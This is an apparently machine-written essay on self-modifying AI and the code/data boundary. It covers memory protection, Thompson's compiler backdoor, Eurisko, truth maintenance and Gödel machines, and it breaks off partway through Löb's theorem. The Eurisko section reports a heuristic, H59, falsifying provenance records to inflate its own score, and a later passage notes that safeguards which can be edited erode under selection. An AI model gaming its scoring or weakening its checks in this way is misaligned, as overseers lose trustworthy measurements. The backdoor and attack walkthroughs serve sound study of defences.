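# Self-modifying AI systems and the boundary between code and data

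## Code, data and feedback in stored-program computers, 1945–2004

In computing, self-modification is a change that a system makes to the instructions it follows. Nearly every computer allows it because it stores instructions in the same memory, and in the same form, as data. A program can write another program, correct an old one or alter its own instructions while it runs. Much ordinary software depends on this. A compiler, for instance, translates what a programmer has written into instructions for the machine.

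Since the 1970s, artificial intelligence researchers have built systems that write their own rules. More recent systems learn from text that earlier systems produced, or edit the programs that run them. If any of these systems accepts its own output without testing it against something outside itself, a mistake in that output can become an instruction and grow with each pass.

Code, in the broad sense used here, is whatever a system follows: machine instructions, rules, the weights of a neural network (the numbers that training adjusts), or text that the system obeys. Data is whatever the system reads or works on without following it. The same bytes can be either, depending on what reads them. A word processor's program file is code when the computer runs it and data when a backup program copies it. A programmer's source text is data to the compiler that translates it. A language model is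 a program that has learned from a large body of text to continue a passage. The processor handles the model's weights as a long table of numbers, yet they determine what it writes.

### One memory for numbers and orders

The Harvard Mark I, an electromechanical calculator of the 1940s, kept instructions and data physically apart. It read its instructions one at a time from punched paper tape and held its numbers in counters, so a calculation could not change the tape. The mathematician John von Neumann (1945) described the alternative in *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC*, where he found it "tempting to treat the entire memory as one organ". The EDVAC was the planned successor to ENIAC, an electronic computer at the University of Pennsylvania. Credit for the idea has long been disputed. The Pennsylvania engineers had begun to think about storing instructions inside the machine at least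 eight months before von Neumann joined them, and two of them, J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, claimed the idea as fundamentally theirs.

Engineers had practical reasons for storing code and data in the same memory. *Reconsidering the Stored-Program Concept* (Haigh, Priestley and Rope, 2014) draws these reasons from the engineers' own lectures. ENIAC's writable electronic memory held just 200 decimal digits, and by Eckert's estimate its cables, switches and function tables held about 7,000 more digits of program and data. A larger and cheaper memory could hold all of this. Designers also would not have to guess how much space to set aside for instructions and how much for numbers, a ratio that varied from problem to problem.

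A year after the EDVAC report, Burks, Goldstine and von Neumann's *Preliminary discussion of the logical design of an electronic computing instrument* explained that a machine whose instructions ("orders") take the form of numbers can replace part of an instruction with a result it has just computed. The paper distinguished total substitution, which clears a memory location and puts a new number there, from partial substitution, which replaces only the part of an order that names a memory location. The aim was to let one sequence of instructions operate on numbers stored in different memory locations.

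A three-line program shows the mechanism. Suppose a machine writes each order as four digits, where a leading 5 means "add to the running total" and the other three digits give the location of the number to add. To sum a list that begins at location 100:

1. 5100 (add the number in location 100 to the total).
2. Add 1 to line 1.
3. Go back to line 1.

Line 1 becomes 5101 after the first pass, 5102 after the second, and so on down the list. It is code when the machine executes it and data when line 2 adds to it.

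A usable version would need a test that ends the loop. Without one, the program goes past the end of its address range. On the 900th pass, line 2 turns 5999 into 6000. If a leading 6 means "store the total", the loop stops adding and begins to overwrite memory from location 000 upward. If the program occupies locations 010 to 012, eleven passes later it replaces its own first line with the running total, and the machine then executes whatever instruction those digits encode.

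Von Neumann's 1945 design let a program change the address in an instruction but not the operation. As Haigh and colleagues point out, one of the 32 bits in each word of memory marked the word as either instruction or data. Writing to a data word replaced all of it, while writing to an instruction word replaced only the address. If 5999 meant "add the number at address 999", increasing it by one would have given 5000, which is still an addition but uses the wrong address, so the sum would be wrong. Later designs, including one from von Neumann's group at Princeton, dropped the restriction. Haigh and colleagues conclude that the stored-program idea, as stated in its founding document, did not include unrestricted self-modification.

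Programmers also came to need self-modifying code less. In the 1945 design, a program had to alter the addresses in its own instructions to end a loop, choose between two courses or step through a table. The machines that were built had a conditional jump instruction, and the Manchester Mark 1 added an index register, a separate counter whose value the machine combines with the address so that the stored instruction can stay the same. Over the following decades programmers came to regard code that rewrites itself at run time as a serious breach of etiquette, and most high-level languages did not support it. It survived in systems software, which has to place a new program in memory before that program can run. ENIAC, which its operators converted to the new style of programming in early 1948, kept its instructions in a memory that programs could read but not write, so a computer can run coded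 programs from memory without being able to change them. Designers who kept that ability did so for convenience and economy.

### Permission to write and permission to run

The Burroughs 5000 (1961) restored the separation between code and data. It enforced the separation more strictly than the EDVAC flag, which had let a program change the addresses inside its own instructions. Burroughs programs reached memory only through descriptors, small records with a tag that marked the memory as code or data. A program could not change any part of what was marked as code or run what was marked as data.

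For a long time, processors for personal computers had no comparable mark on each block of memory, and attackers exploited this. The classic method is the buffer overflow. A program sets aside room for, say, 100 characters of input but does not check the length, and an attacker sends 400. The extra characters overwrite neighbouring memory with machine instructions and a new return address, the place where the program should resume when its current task ends. The new address points to the attacker's instructions, so the processor runs them.

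In May 2003 the operating system OpenBSD shipped with a general defense called W^X ("write xor execute"). Memory is divided into fixed-size blocks called pages, and under W^X a page may be writable or executable but never both. Microsoft added a similar feature, Data Execution Prevention, to Windows XP in 2004, and Linux supported the necessary processor feature from August 2004. The attacker's 400 characters still arrive, but they land in a page that the processor will not execute, so trying to run them raises an error.

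Some legitimate programs need to do what the rule forbids. A just-in-time compiler writes machine instructions to memory as data while a program is running, then runs them as code. Web browsers contain such compilers because JavaScript programs arrive as text and run much faster once translated. Engineers disagree about how to do this. Most browsers use the simpler method, which is to write to a page of memory first and make it executable afterwards. Other engineers argue that a page that has ever been writable should never run, so they map the same memory at two addresses, one that allows writing and one that allows execution. Supporters of the simpler method reply that two addresses are safe only if they belong to separate processes, and that communication between processes is slower than changing a page's permissions. Firefox enforced the rule for its JavaScript engine from 2016 to 2023,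 then relaxed it on some platforms to gain speed. Making an exception for these compilers also allows an attack called JIT spraying, in which attackers write a script whose translation contains the instructions they want, and the compiler places those instructions in executable memory.

A larger limitation is that the rule stops a processor from running data as instructions but does not stop data from determining which existing instructions run. Return addresses are data, and they have to be writable. In return-oriented programming, an attacker overwrites them with a list of addresses, each pointing to a fragment of the program's own code. The processor runs the fragments in the attacker's order, without any new instructions being added or any page violating the rule. Operating systems make this harder by loading code at random addresses, so that the attacker has to discover where the fragments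 are.

The same gap exists wherever one program interprets the input of another. A spreadsheet formula or a configuration script may sit in a memory page that the processor will never execute, but the interpreter, which is trusted and executable, reads it and carries it out. W^X governs only the lowest level. Each interpreter above that level either makes its own distinction between input it follows as instructions and input it only reads, or fails to make one. Prompt injection, in which a language model follows an instruction inside text that it should only have read, is a failure at one of these higher levels.

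### Thompson's compiler

Permissions of this kind also assume that whoever has write access can be trusted with it. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed how far this assumption extends in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984). He combined two tricks, each harmless alone, to build up to a compiler that inserts a backdoor into other programs and continues to do so after every trace of the attack has been removed from its source code.

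Thompson described a program that prints its own source. It holds a long list of character codes that represents the body of the program. When it runs, it prints the list first as numbers, which reproduces the list, and then as text, which reproduces the body. The same list therefore serves as both data and program text. Thompson stressed that such a program can carry any amount of extra material and copy it along with the rest.

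The other trick gives a compiler information that its source code does not contain. The C compiler is itself written in C. Suppose its maintainers want it to accept the symbol `\v` for the vertical tab, a character whose code is 11. If they write "for `\v`, produce `\v`", the existing compiler rejects the line because it does not yet recognize `\v`. So they write "for `\v`, produce 11" once, compile, and install the result. The new compiler accepts the circular version, which can then permanently replace the line containing 11. The number no longer appears in the source, but it remains in the binary, the compiled form that the machine runs, and each compiler copies it into the next one it compiles.

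Thompson then put the pieces together:

1. He adds a test to the compiler's source that recognises the source of the Unix login command. When the test matches, the compiler produces a login program that accepts the user's proper password and also a password that Thompson knows.
2. He adds a test that recognises the source of the compiler itself. When that one matches, the compiler inserts both tests into its output, by means of the self-printing trick.
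3. He compiles the altered source with the ordinary compiler and installs the result as the official one.
4. He deletes both tests from the source.

From this point on, the source is clean, so inspecting it reveals no fault. A cautious administrator might recompile the compiler from that source, but the installed binary does the compiling. It recognises the compiler's source and writes both tests into the new binary. In the terms set out above, the clean source is data in this operation and the old binary is the code. Repeating the rebuild does not remove the tests, because each new compiler is built by one that already contains them.

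A system's ability to rebuild itself from a sound specification is therefore weak evidence that the system is sound. The next version depends on the version that builds it, and on the one before that, as well as on the specification. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." His example was a compiler, but an assembler, a program loader or a processor's microcode would have served as well, and the lower the level, the harder the fault is to find. He got the idea from an Air Force critique of the security of Multics, an earlier operating system. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) replaces the compiler with a self-modifying AI coding agent.

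The lecture proves that the attack is possible, but not that it is common or invulnerable. The fault survives only as long as its tests still recognise the compiler's source, so a thorough rewrite could defeat it. It can also be detected. *Trusting Trust*, a page of personal notes that relies on online discussions, reports that Thompson confirmed having carried out the attack internally. According to these notes, which are second-hand and deserve some caution, someone in another department noticed that the compiler grew by one byte every time it compiled itself, because a mishandled piece of text in the hidden code gained an extra null character each time. The investigators found the fault by measuring the compiler's output rather than by reading its source. They removed it unintentionally when they recompiled from assembly language while debugging, which bypassed the faulty binary.

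A systematic defence against a hidden test in a compiler can use a second compiler, of independent origin, to compile the suspect compiler's clean source. The result is a new compiler that should behave as the source specifies, though its bytes will differ from the suspect compiler's because a different tool produced them. The new compiler and the suspect one then each compile that source. If neither contains a hidden test and compilation always gives the same output for the same input, the two outputs should match byte for byte. A hidden test in the suspect compiler would show up as a difference. The second compiler can have other faults, as long as it doesn't share this one.

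### How an error grows in a loop

Thompson's compiler is an example of a feedback loop, a process in which a system's output becomes part of its later input. Such loops date back to the first stored-program designs. Von Neumann wrote that the EDVAC's memory would be used, among other things, to store the intermediate results of one time step of a calculation for use in the next. He also warned that any error might spoil the entire output, and expected that recognising and correcting faults would generally require human intervention.

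A one-line equation describes how an error behaves in such a process:

e(t+1) = g · e(t) + u

Here e(t) is the size of the error after t passes, g is the factor by which each pass multiplies the existing error, and u is the new error each pass adds. The existing error shrinks if g is below 1 and grows if g is above 1. If g is below 1, the total error settles at u / (1 − g), where each pass removes as much error as it adds. If g is 1 or more and u is positive, the error never settles.

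Suppose each pass multiplies the existing error by g and adds one unit (u = 1), starting from no error (e(0) = 0). With g = 0.5, the error goes 1, 1.5, 1.75 and settles at 2. With g = 1.2, it goes 1, 2.2, 3.64 and reaches about 26 after ten passes. If something outside the process examines each result and removes a quarter of the error carried over, the factor drops to 0.75 × 1.2 = 0.9, and the error settles at 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10.

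| Passes | g = 0.5 | g = 1.2 | g = 1.2, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 7.4 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 26.0 | 6.5 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 186.7 | 8.8 |
| No end | 2 | no limit | 10 |

The check in this example misses three quarters of the inherited error, but it still keeps the total error from growing without limit. At g = 1.2, the check must remove more than a sixth of the inherited error to do this. If it removes only a tenth, the inherited error is still multiplied by 1.08 on each pass, so the total grows more slowly but does not stop growing. More careful work on each new pass reduces the error without limiting it. Halving u reduces the error after ten passes from 26 to 13, but the error continues to grow at the same rate.

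Thompson's hidden tests correspond to g = 1 with u = 0, because each generation inherits the planted fault unchanged. The extra null character in the anecdote corresponds to g = 1 with u = 1, since each generation added one more byte, which is how someone noticed it. Errors in real systems seldom reduce to one number, g changes from pass to pass, and growth eventually meets some limit, even if only a full memory or a crash. The equation still helps distinguish the rate at which a system makes mistakes from the rate at which it inherits them, which people tend to confuse.

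A runaway loop is a feedback loop in which an error, a score or the use of resources grows with each pass until something outside stops it. The output that feeds such a loop can return by four routes:

| Route | What the system produces | How it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Program text | Instructions, or a new version of its own program | The machine runs them |
| Rules and scores | Rules of thumb, and numbers that rank them | The system consults them when it chooses what to do next |
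| Training data | Text, images or judgements | A later round of training adjusts the weights to fit them |
| Context | Notes, summaries, earlier answers | A language model reads them before it produces its next words |

An AI system's behavior can be changed through its program, its weights or its context, which for a language model is all the text it is currently processing. These changes differ in how visible they are. An engineer can compare an altered program file with the previous version, whereas altering the weights produces billions of slightly different numbers. A sentence in the context can redirect the system without changing its program or weights.

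Designers have proposed three kinds of boundary. The oldest restricts permission to write, as the EDVAC flag, the Burroughs tags and W^X do. In terms of the equation, it lets nothing return by the route it closes. This works well where a system doesn't need to write code, and badly where writing code is its purpose, as in just-in-time compilers. A protected layer is a part of a system that the rest of the system cannot change.

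Provenance is the record of where a piece of information came from and what it rests on. None of the memory protections described above keeps one. A tag records the type of a memory word but not who wrote it, and Thompson's binary did not record which compiler had built it. A system with such a record can give less weight to a statement that rests only on its own earlier output. This lowers g, although the system's output can still return as input.

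An outside check, such as an independent compiler, tests an output against something that the system did not produce and cannot alter. If the system produced the standard of comparison, the standard may contain the same fault as the output, as when Thompson's compiler rebuilds itself. If the system can alter the check, errors can affect the check too, and a check that removes a quarter of the error today may remove only a tenth next month. An outside check therefore depends on a protected layer to keep it in place.

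Capability could grow by the same equation as error if a system improved its own ability to make improvements, and so gained more on each pass than on the last. The two kinds of growth are easy to confuse from inside the loop because both can appear as a rising score. A system whose output influences its own score can raise it by doing the task better or by corrupting the measurement, and only a test the system does not influence can distinguish the two. Evidence of one kind of growth is therefore not evidence of the other. The C compiler is a modest example. It kept the code for the vertical tab through every generation and could have kept it indefinitely, but it did not acquire the code by compiling itself, because someone had to look up the number 11 on a chart and type it in.

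## Eurisko and the first protected layer, 1976–1986

Eurisko was a program that wrote rules of thumb for itself, scored them by their results and used them to write more rules. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, conceived it in 1976. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat reported the program's successes and its failures, including a rule that earned almost the highest possible score by falsifying a record. He responded by protecting a small part of the program so that the rest could not modify it.

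Lenat's earlier program, AM (Automated Mathematician), started from elementary set theory and rediscovered arithmetic and the prime numbers. It worked by altering short pieces of Lisp, a programming language in which programs and data take the same form. For example, replacing "set" with "list" in a test for "a set of sets" produces a test for a new, broader concept. AM could invent concepts, but it couldn't change the rules of thumb that guided it, which Lenat called heuristics. These suited sets better than numbers. Johnson (1984), who interviewed Lenat, reports in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* that the share of good concepts in AM's output fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. Lenat decided that the program needed to discover new heuristics as well as new concepts.

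### Rules that act on rules

Letting AM's heuristics operate on one another was the obvious approach, but it produced terrible results. Each heuristic had an IF part and a THEN part, many of which were more than a page of Lisp, and a blind change to code that long almost always breaks it. Over six years Lenat divided the heuristics into dozens of small named fields, reducing the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3. Changes to these smaller pieces began to produce rules that worked.

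Eurisko kept everything it knew in records called units, and the named fields of a unit were its slots. Here are some slots of the unit for the energy gun, a weapon in a war game to which Lenat applied the program:

| Slot | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| IsA | Offensive weapon, defensive weapon, physical game object | The classes it belongs to |
| Worth | 100, originally 500 | How useful energy guns are on a ship |
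| MyWorth | 400, originally 500 | How useful this unit has been to Eurisko |
| MyCreator | DLenat | The person who typed in the unit, or the rule that produced it |

Scores ran from 0 to 1,000. The Worth of energy guns fell because in simulated battles a ship could carry enough armor to stop them. MyWorth fell because Eurisko spent time looking for analogies between energy guns and other weapons and found little. MyCreator, a simple form of provenance, held Lenat's name in every unit at the start of a run. As Eurisko produced its own units, more and more of these slots held the name of a heuristic.

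Heuristics were units too, with slots for the conditions under which they applied and the actions they took. A heuristic that altered units could therefore alter heuristics. Lenat saw no need to separate rules from rules about rules. (Eurisko later made the separation anyway, partly because it found that rules took much longer to run on other rules than on ordinary concepts.)

The control loop, which decides what the program does next, was also a unit. It selected something to work on, did the work and reviewed the result. It ran at three levels: a topic such as number theory, a task within that topic, and a single heuristic that might help with the task. *Overview of EURISKO* (Greiner, 1981), an unpublished paper by a builder of the language Eurisko was written in, showed how small a change could be. Replacing one "<" with ">" in the unit that picks the next task would make Eurisko start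 with the least promising task on its list. Stored-program computers had already let a program modify its own instructions as if they were numbers, and Eurisko could also modify its methods and its standards of success.

One episode shows the design working as Lenat intended. A heuristic called H12 had succeeded many times, so another heuristic proposed a more general version of it. Eurisko made one by replacing AND with OR in the quick test for whether H12 might be relevant. The new version passed this test much more often, but the slower, stricter test that followed let through no more cases than before. Eurisko deleted the new version and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, such as one against ever replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions. It gave each rule only some chance of being followed, tracked their performance, and eventually kept one of them and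 a variant of another.

### What went wrong

Lenat had made the control loop editable so that Eurisko could improve it, but every attempt "resulted in bugs", which he put down to the program's inadequate mastery of programming and of models of learning. The explicit loop did allow Eurisko to tell a user what it was doing and why, and to detect when it was probably stuck in an infinite loop by using each function's usual running time. But Greiner acknowledged that users still made almost all the significant changes to the system, and much of his paper describes what he expected it to do later.

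Eurisko had a little more success with the rest of its code. Lisp has two tests of equality. EQ tests whether two expressions refer to the same object in memory, while EQUAL also accepts separate objects with the same contents. Eurisko identified EQ as a faster special case of EQUAL and began substituting one for the other in its own functions. Most of these substitutions were useless or introduced errors, though a few were improvements. It also learned to overwrite basic Lisp objects, which let it destroy the environment it ran in. Lenat found this hard to prevent. He compared a large program to a structure in unstable equilibrium, where a random change is far more likely to cause an error than an improvement.

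The heuristic H59 caused a different kind of trouble, because it had no bug. It was among the first that Eurisko wrote, and its Worth quickly rose to 999. Lenat and his colleagues examined it and at first could not see why it was so valuable. H59 was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko made a new conjecture with a high Worth. Johnson gives a slightly different version, in which the heuristic searched the new concepts for those with the highest Worth and put its name in their MyCreator slots. In both versions it falsified the provenance record, and the scoring procedure accepted the result.

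Lenat does not give the formula that turned credit into Worth, so the numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose ten ordinary heuristics and H59 each start with a Worth of 500. In each round the ordinary heuristics make five valuable conjectures between them, and every name on a conjecture earns one credit. A credit closes 5% of the gap between a heuristic's Worth and 1,000, so after n credits:

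Worth = 1000 − 500 × 0.95ⁿ

An ordinary heuristic earns a credit every two rounds on average, while H59 earns five credits in every round. After ten rounds, the ordinary heuristics have a Worth of about 613 and H59 has about 962. H59 reaches 999 during the 25th round without having discovered anything, while the others average about 737 at that point.

The danger is greater when the program uses Worth to decide what to keep and copy. Eurisko had a heuristic that recommended generalizing any operator with a long record of success, and by its record H59 was the most successful. The program might, for example, have room for eleven heuristics and repeatedly replace an ordinary one with a variant of H59 that puts its name on conjectures in the same way.

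| Ordinary heuristics | H59 and its variants | Valuable conjectures per round | Credits per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| 8 | 3 | 4 | 16 |
| 6 | 5 | 3 | 18 |
| 4 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 |

Total credit keeps rising until six ordinary heuristics remain, and by then the program is making 40% fewer discoveries than before. Anyone who watched only the credit would think the program was improving. Lenat reports nothing like this second stage, because he noticed H59's score and looked at what the heuristic did. Coding agents that defeat their own scoring would pose the same problem four decades later.

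Another heuristic, which arose from what Lenat called a "daring but ill-advised experiment", stated that all machine-written heuristics were terrible and should be eliminated. By luck, Eurisko chose this heuristic, itself machine-written, as one of the first to delete, which ended the purge. If the program had worked through 100 such heuristics in random order, it would on average have deleted about half of them before reaching this one. The project had expected something similar. An internal draft, *EURISKO and RLL paragraphs for NLM cannibalization* (1980), gives the example of a rule that destroys any unit whose record-keeping uses too many resources, and notes that the rule might eventually apply to itself.

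### The protected layer

H59 was hard to stop because any ordinary safeguard would have been another editable part of Eurisko. If Lenat had added a heuristic that removed false names from the list of discoverers, other heuristics could have lowered its Worth until it seldom ran, narrowed its conditions until it never applied, or deleted it. A check inside the control loop would have been no safer, because the loop was also an editable unit, and a second check guarding the first would have had the same weakness.

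Eurisko produced variations and kept those that scored well. If a safeguard held down the scores of some heuristics, any change that weakened it would raise those scores, and the program would tend to keep the change. This could happen without any heuristic having the goal of disabling the safeguard.

Lenat therefore set aside a protected layer, a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify. Unlike the Burroughs tags and W^X, which apply one rule to all code, this layer left most of Eurisko's rules open to change, including those that wrote other rules.

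Lenat described the layer in one sentence and did not list its contents. It presumably contained at least the procedure that assigns credit. Protecting that procedure alone would not have stopped H59, which left the procedure unchanged and altered the names it read. To block H59, a protected layer also has to control the record of discoverers, for instance by recording a heuristic's name when that heuristic produces something and rejecting later additions. Lenat does not explain whether his layer did this.

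A protected score can still be a poor measure. The war game Traveller is the clearest example, because Eurisko could not change its rules. Players spent an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. Eurisko designed fleets, fought simulated battles between them and drew design rules from the results, and its fleets won national tournaments in 1981 and 1982. Under the game's rules, a hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so 370 became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 crew members and gave them 101, so the first hit still left enough crew.

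Lenat wrote that Eurisko had found loopholes in the game and few, if any, principles of naval design. He was content with this because he wanted to win the tournament. A navy that used the same simulator to design real ships would have gotten poor designs, even though Eurisko had not changed the scoring. After the 1981 tournament, the organizers changed the rules to remove the loopholes, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a different fleet. A protected layer stops a system from changing its test, but people still have to notice when the test is wrong and fix it.

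### How far the evidence goes

The account of H59 comes from Lenat alone. Johnson's article is independent journalism, but it relies on interviews with him and on his papers. Eurisko did not run unattended for long. During the work on Traveller, Lenat reviewed its output after every 12 hours or so of machine time, removed heuristics he considered invalid and rewarded those he understood and liked. He divided the credit for the 1981 victory 60/40 between himself and the program, and said neither could have won alone. It is unknown how Eurisko would have developed without these regular reviews. The battles tested its fleets, but Lenat still found flawed design rules that Eurisko would have wasted a great deal of time on before correcting them.

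For forty years, hardly anyone could examine the program. In November 2023 a programmer found its source files in an archive of Stanford's old computer system, where a password had protected them until Lenat's death. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, by White_Flame, describes the find and reports that another user later ran Eurisko "with almost no changes". That user, seveno4, has published a copy in *EURISKO*, with instructions for running it under Medley Interlisp, a modern revival of the Lisp system Lenat wrote it for.

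The recovered files show that Eurisko was a working program, which some later readers had reason to question. They also support part of Lenat's description. In Lenat (1981), the log of a run from March of that year, a task to find examples of perfect squares has a rating of 825, a reason for doing it and a tag crediting a heuristic called H7. Neither White_Flame nor seveno4 mentions H59 or the protected layer. The files date from Lenat's years at Stanford, and the long Traveller runs took place on Xerox machines, so the archive may not include the version that contained H59 and the protected layer.

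### Beliefs that carry their reasons

Even an accurate MyCreator slot would have had limited value. It records which heuristic produced a statement but not the premises the statement depends on, so it cannot show which conclusions to withdraw when a premise turns out to be false.

Lenat (1983), in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, illustrated the problem using three rules, which recommend lime for cleaning up spills of sulphuric, acetic and hydrochloric acid respectively. If the lime runs out, a program might replace it with lye, a similar chemical, in all three rules. This works for acetic and hydrochloric acid, where the lime only neutralizes the acid. With sulphuric acid, lime also forms an insoluble compound that settles out, and lye does not. A program that had stored the reason for each rule could have made the substitution only where it was valid. Eurisko partly did this. It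 could store an indication of how a value was justified along with the value itself, but Lenat described no general procedure for withdrawing a conclusion once its justification had failed.

Jon Doyle, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had published such a procedure in *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979). A reasoning program supplies statements and their justifications, and the truth maintenance system works out which statements to believe at present. In the simplest case, a justification lists other statements that must all be believed, while a premise needs no further support. Doyle also allowed a justification to list statements that must not be believed, so "this bird flies" can rest on "this is a bird" as long as nothing supports "this is a penguin".

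A statement is believed if it has at least one valid justification and its support is well-founded, meaning that the support can be traced back to premises without passing through the statement itself. Loops of justification are common and often harmless. If x + y = 4, a program can work out x from y and y from x, and it should store both steps. The loop is harmful only if the program treats it as a reason to believe either value.

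Take two statements about a heuristic:

- A: this heuristic is reliable.
- B: this heuristic's latest conjecture is valuable.

Let A be the statement that a heuristic is reliable, and B the statement that its conjecture is valuable. The program has recorded B as a justification for A, because valuable conjectures are evidence of a reliable heuristic. It has also recorded A as a justification for B, because a reliable heuristic's conjectures are probably valuable. B has one other justification, T, a test that the conjecture passed. The program accepts both statements because T supports B and B supports A. Then someone finds that the test was faulty, and the program withdraws T.

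Without the requirement of well-founded support, the program checks only that each statement has a valid justification. After B loses T, the program keeps B because it still accepts A, and keeps A because it still accepts B. It keeps both indefinitely, though neither has any support outside the loop. The outcome is worse if the program also treats each trip around the loop as new evidence. If T doubled the odds of B, counting it again on each of five passes would multiply those odds by 32.

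With the requirement, the program proceeds as follows:

1. It sets aside B, whose support came from T, and then A, whose support came from B.
2. It looks for another justification for B. The only one left depends on A, which it has set aside.
3. It looks for another justification for A and finds only B, which it has also set aside.
4. It stops believing both.

The program keeps the justifications themselves. If the conjecture later passes a sound test, B becomes believable again and A follows from it.

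Johan de Kleer, of Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, reached the same result by a different method in *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986). His system labels each statement with the sets of assumptions from which it follows. If T is the only assumption in the example, A and B are both labeled {T}. Passing the label back from A to B adds nothing, because B already has it. If a second assumption U supports A, both statements are labeled {T} and {U}, and both still hold if either assumption is removed. Without any assumption, the labels stay empty however many times the program goes around the loop.

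De Kleer's labels also let a program compare several sets of assumptions at once, whereas Doyle's system had to revise its beliefs each time it switched sets. However, the number of possible sets doubles with each new assumption, so 20 assumptions allow more than a million. De Kleer's system reduces the number by discarding any set that leads to a contradiction and any that contains a smaller set sufficient for the same conclusion.

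Truth maintenance removes one cause of runaway loops, since a statement gains no strength from its own consequences. However, it does not verify the premises or the recorded justifications. If a heuristic like H59 could write to those records, it could enter its own conclusion as a premise or cite a test that never took place, and the truth maintenance system would still classify the support as well-founded. The records of justification therefore need the same protection as the score.

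## Self-modification by proof and the limits of self-trust, 2003–2016

Lenat barred Eurisko from modifying a small part of its own code so that it could not corrupt its scoring. In *Gödel Machines*, Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), a computer scientist at the Swiss research institute IDSIA, proposed a self-modifying program with almost no protected layer. A Gödel machine may rewrite any part of its software, including the part that approves rewrites, but only after it has proved that the rewrite will raise its expected utility, a measure of how well it is expected to perform over its remaining lifetime. Schmidhuber named the design after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical formulas that refer to themselves.

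The design works only if the machine can rely on its own proofs, including proofs that it or a later version has not yet found. A theorem from the 1950s limits how far any consistent system can justify that reliance.

### The Gödel machine

The machine starts with two programs that run side by side. A problem solver, which can be any ordinary learning algorithm, deals with the outside world, and a proof searcher looks for useful rewrites. The proof searcher works from axioms, which are statements accepted without proof. These cover the hardware, the rewards, the environment, arithmetic and probability, the utility function, and the machine's own initial program. The initial program contains the axioms that describe it, but this is no more circular than Thompson's program that prints its own source.

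In the standard version, utility is the expected sum of all rewards from the present until the end of the machine's life. Rewards arrive as inputs. One of Schmidhuber's sample axioms adds 3 to the total whenever two particular input bits are both 1.

The searcher runs short programs called proof techniques, which build proofs line by line. Only six instructions can change a proof, and none of them can add an invalid line. A rewrite then takes place as follows:

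1. A proof technique writes a candidate program, called switchprog, that would alter some or all of the machine.
2. It extends its proof until the last line is a target theorem. This states that, at a given time t₁, utility is higher if a certain bit, the switchbit, is 1 than if it is 0.
3. An instruction called check confirms that the line has the right form and that enough time remains before t₁. If not, the search continues.
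4. Check sets the switchbit to 1, waits until t₁ has passed and hands control to switchprog. Nothing else can set the bit or start switchprog.

If the switchbit stays at 0, the machine keeps searching, so the target theorem compares the candidate with everything the search might find later. Suppose a rewrite would add 5 units of utility compared with never changing, but further search is expected to add 8. The target theorem is then false, and the machine keeps searching. Schmidhuber calls any rewrite that passes this comparison globally optimal, given the utility function and assuming that the axioms are consistent. The comparison also covers the machine's whole remaining lifetime, including later rewrites. The machine can replace its utility function only if it proves that the replacement is better according to the old one.

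The search divides its time among proof techniques according to a probability assigned to each in advance. In phase i, a technique with probability P runs for at most 2ⁱ × P steps. A technique with a probability of 1/1,024 that needs 1,000 steps therefore succeeds in phase 20, when its limit reaches 1,024. By then the search may have run about two million steps across all techniques, roughly 2,000 times as many as the successful one needed. Because this ratio stays constant as problems get harder, the search is efficient by the usual standard in computer science, but it can still be far too slow to use.

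Schmidhuber presents no working machine. He ends his paper by asking which theorems a builder should supply as extra axioms so that the searcher does not have to prove them. The machine's proofs are also only as reliable as its axioms. If the axioms contradict each other, every statement has a proof, including the target theorem for a disastrous rewrite. If they are consistent but describe the environment wrongly, the machine can still prove that a harmful change is useful. Schmidhuber acknowledges that physical hardware makes errors, and suggests that a realistic version would work with statements that hold only with some probability.

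### Refusing what it cannot prove

Rice's theorem, from 1953, seems at first to rule out any such machine. It shows that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether what that program computes has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does.

No checker can always tell whether a program will ever print the word ERASE. For any program Q, one can write a new program that runs Q without showing its output and then prints ERASE. The new program prints the word only if Q finishes, so a checker that always worked could tell whether any given program will finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this is impossible.

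A Gödel machine avoids the difficulty because it doesn't need a correct answer in every case. It rewrites itself only when it finds a proof that the change would help. Suppose 40 of 100 candidate rewrites would help, and the machine can prove this for 15 of them in the time it has. If its axioms are true, it will accept no harmful rewrite, but it will also pass over the other 25 good ones, because it can't distinguish them from the 60 that wouldn't help.

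Schmidhuber did not consider this a serious loss, because Rice's theorem concerns functions with infinitely many possible inputs, while a machine with a limited life meets a limited number of events. He also argued that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, humans cannot do much either. This second argument is less convincing, because engineers routinely adopt improvements they have tested but not proved. Schmidhuber's own earlier systems did the same, using a "success-story algorithm" that undid self-modifications unless faster gains in reward followed. He regarded this method as theoretically weaker because it does not look for provably optimal changes. The coding agents of the 2020s use benchmarks instead of proofs.

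### Löb's theorem

A harder problem arises when a rewrite leaves the proof searcher in place. The new version will make further changes whenever it proves them useful, and the old version cannot predict what those changes will be. The easiest way to show that they will be good is to assume that whatever the machine proves is true. However, a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that no consistent theory capable of ordinary arithmetic can prove that everything it proves is true.

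Let T be such a theory, and write □P for "T proves P". T can express this statement because a proof is a string of symbols, which a number can encode. Löb's theorem states:

If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

The assumption says that T can prove "if I prove P, then P is true". According to the theorem, T can do this only for statements it can prove anyway. A theory that trusts all its own proofs therefore collapses:

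1. Suppose T proves □P → P for every statement P.
2. Let P be 0 = 1. T then proves □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1.
3. By Löb's theorem, T proves 0 = 1.
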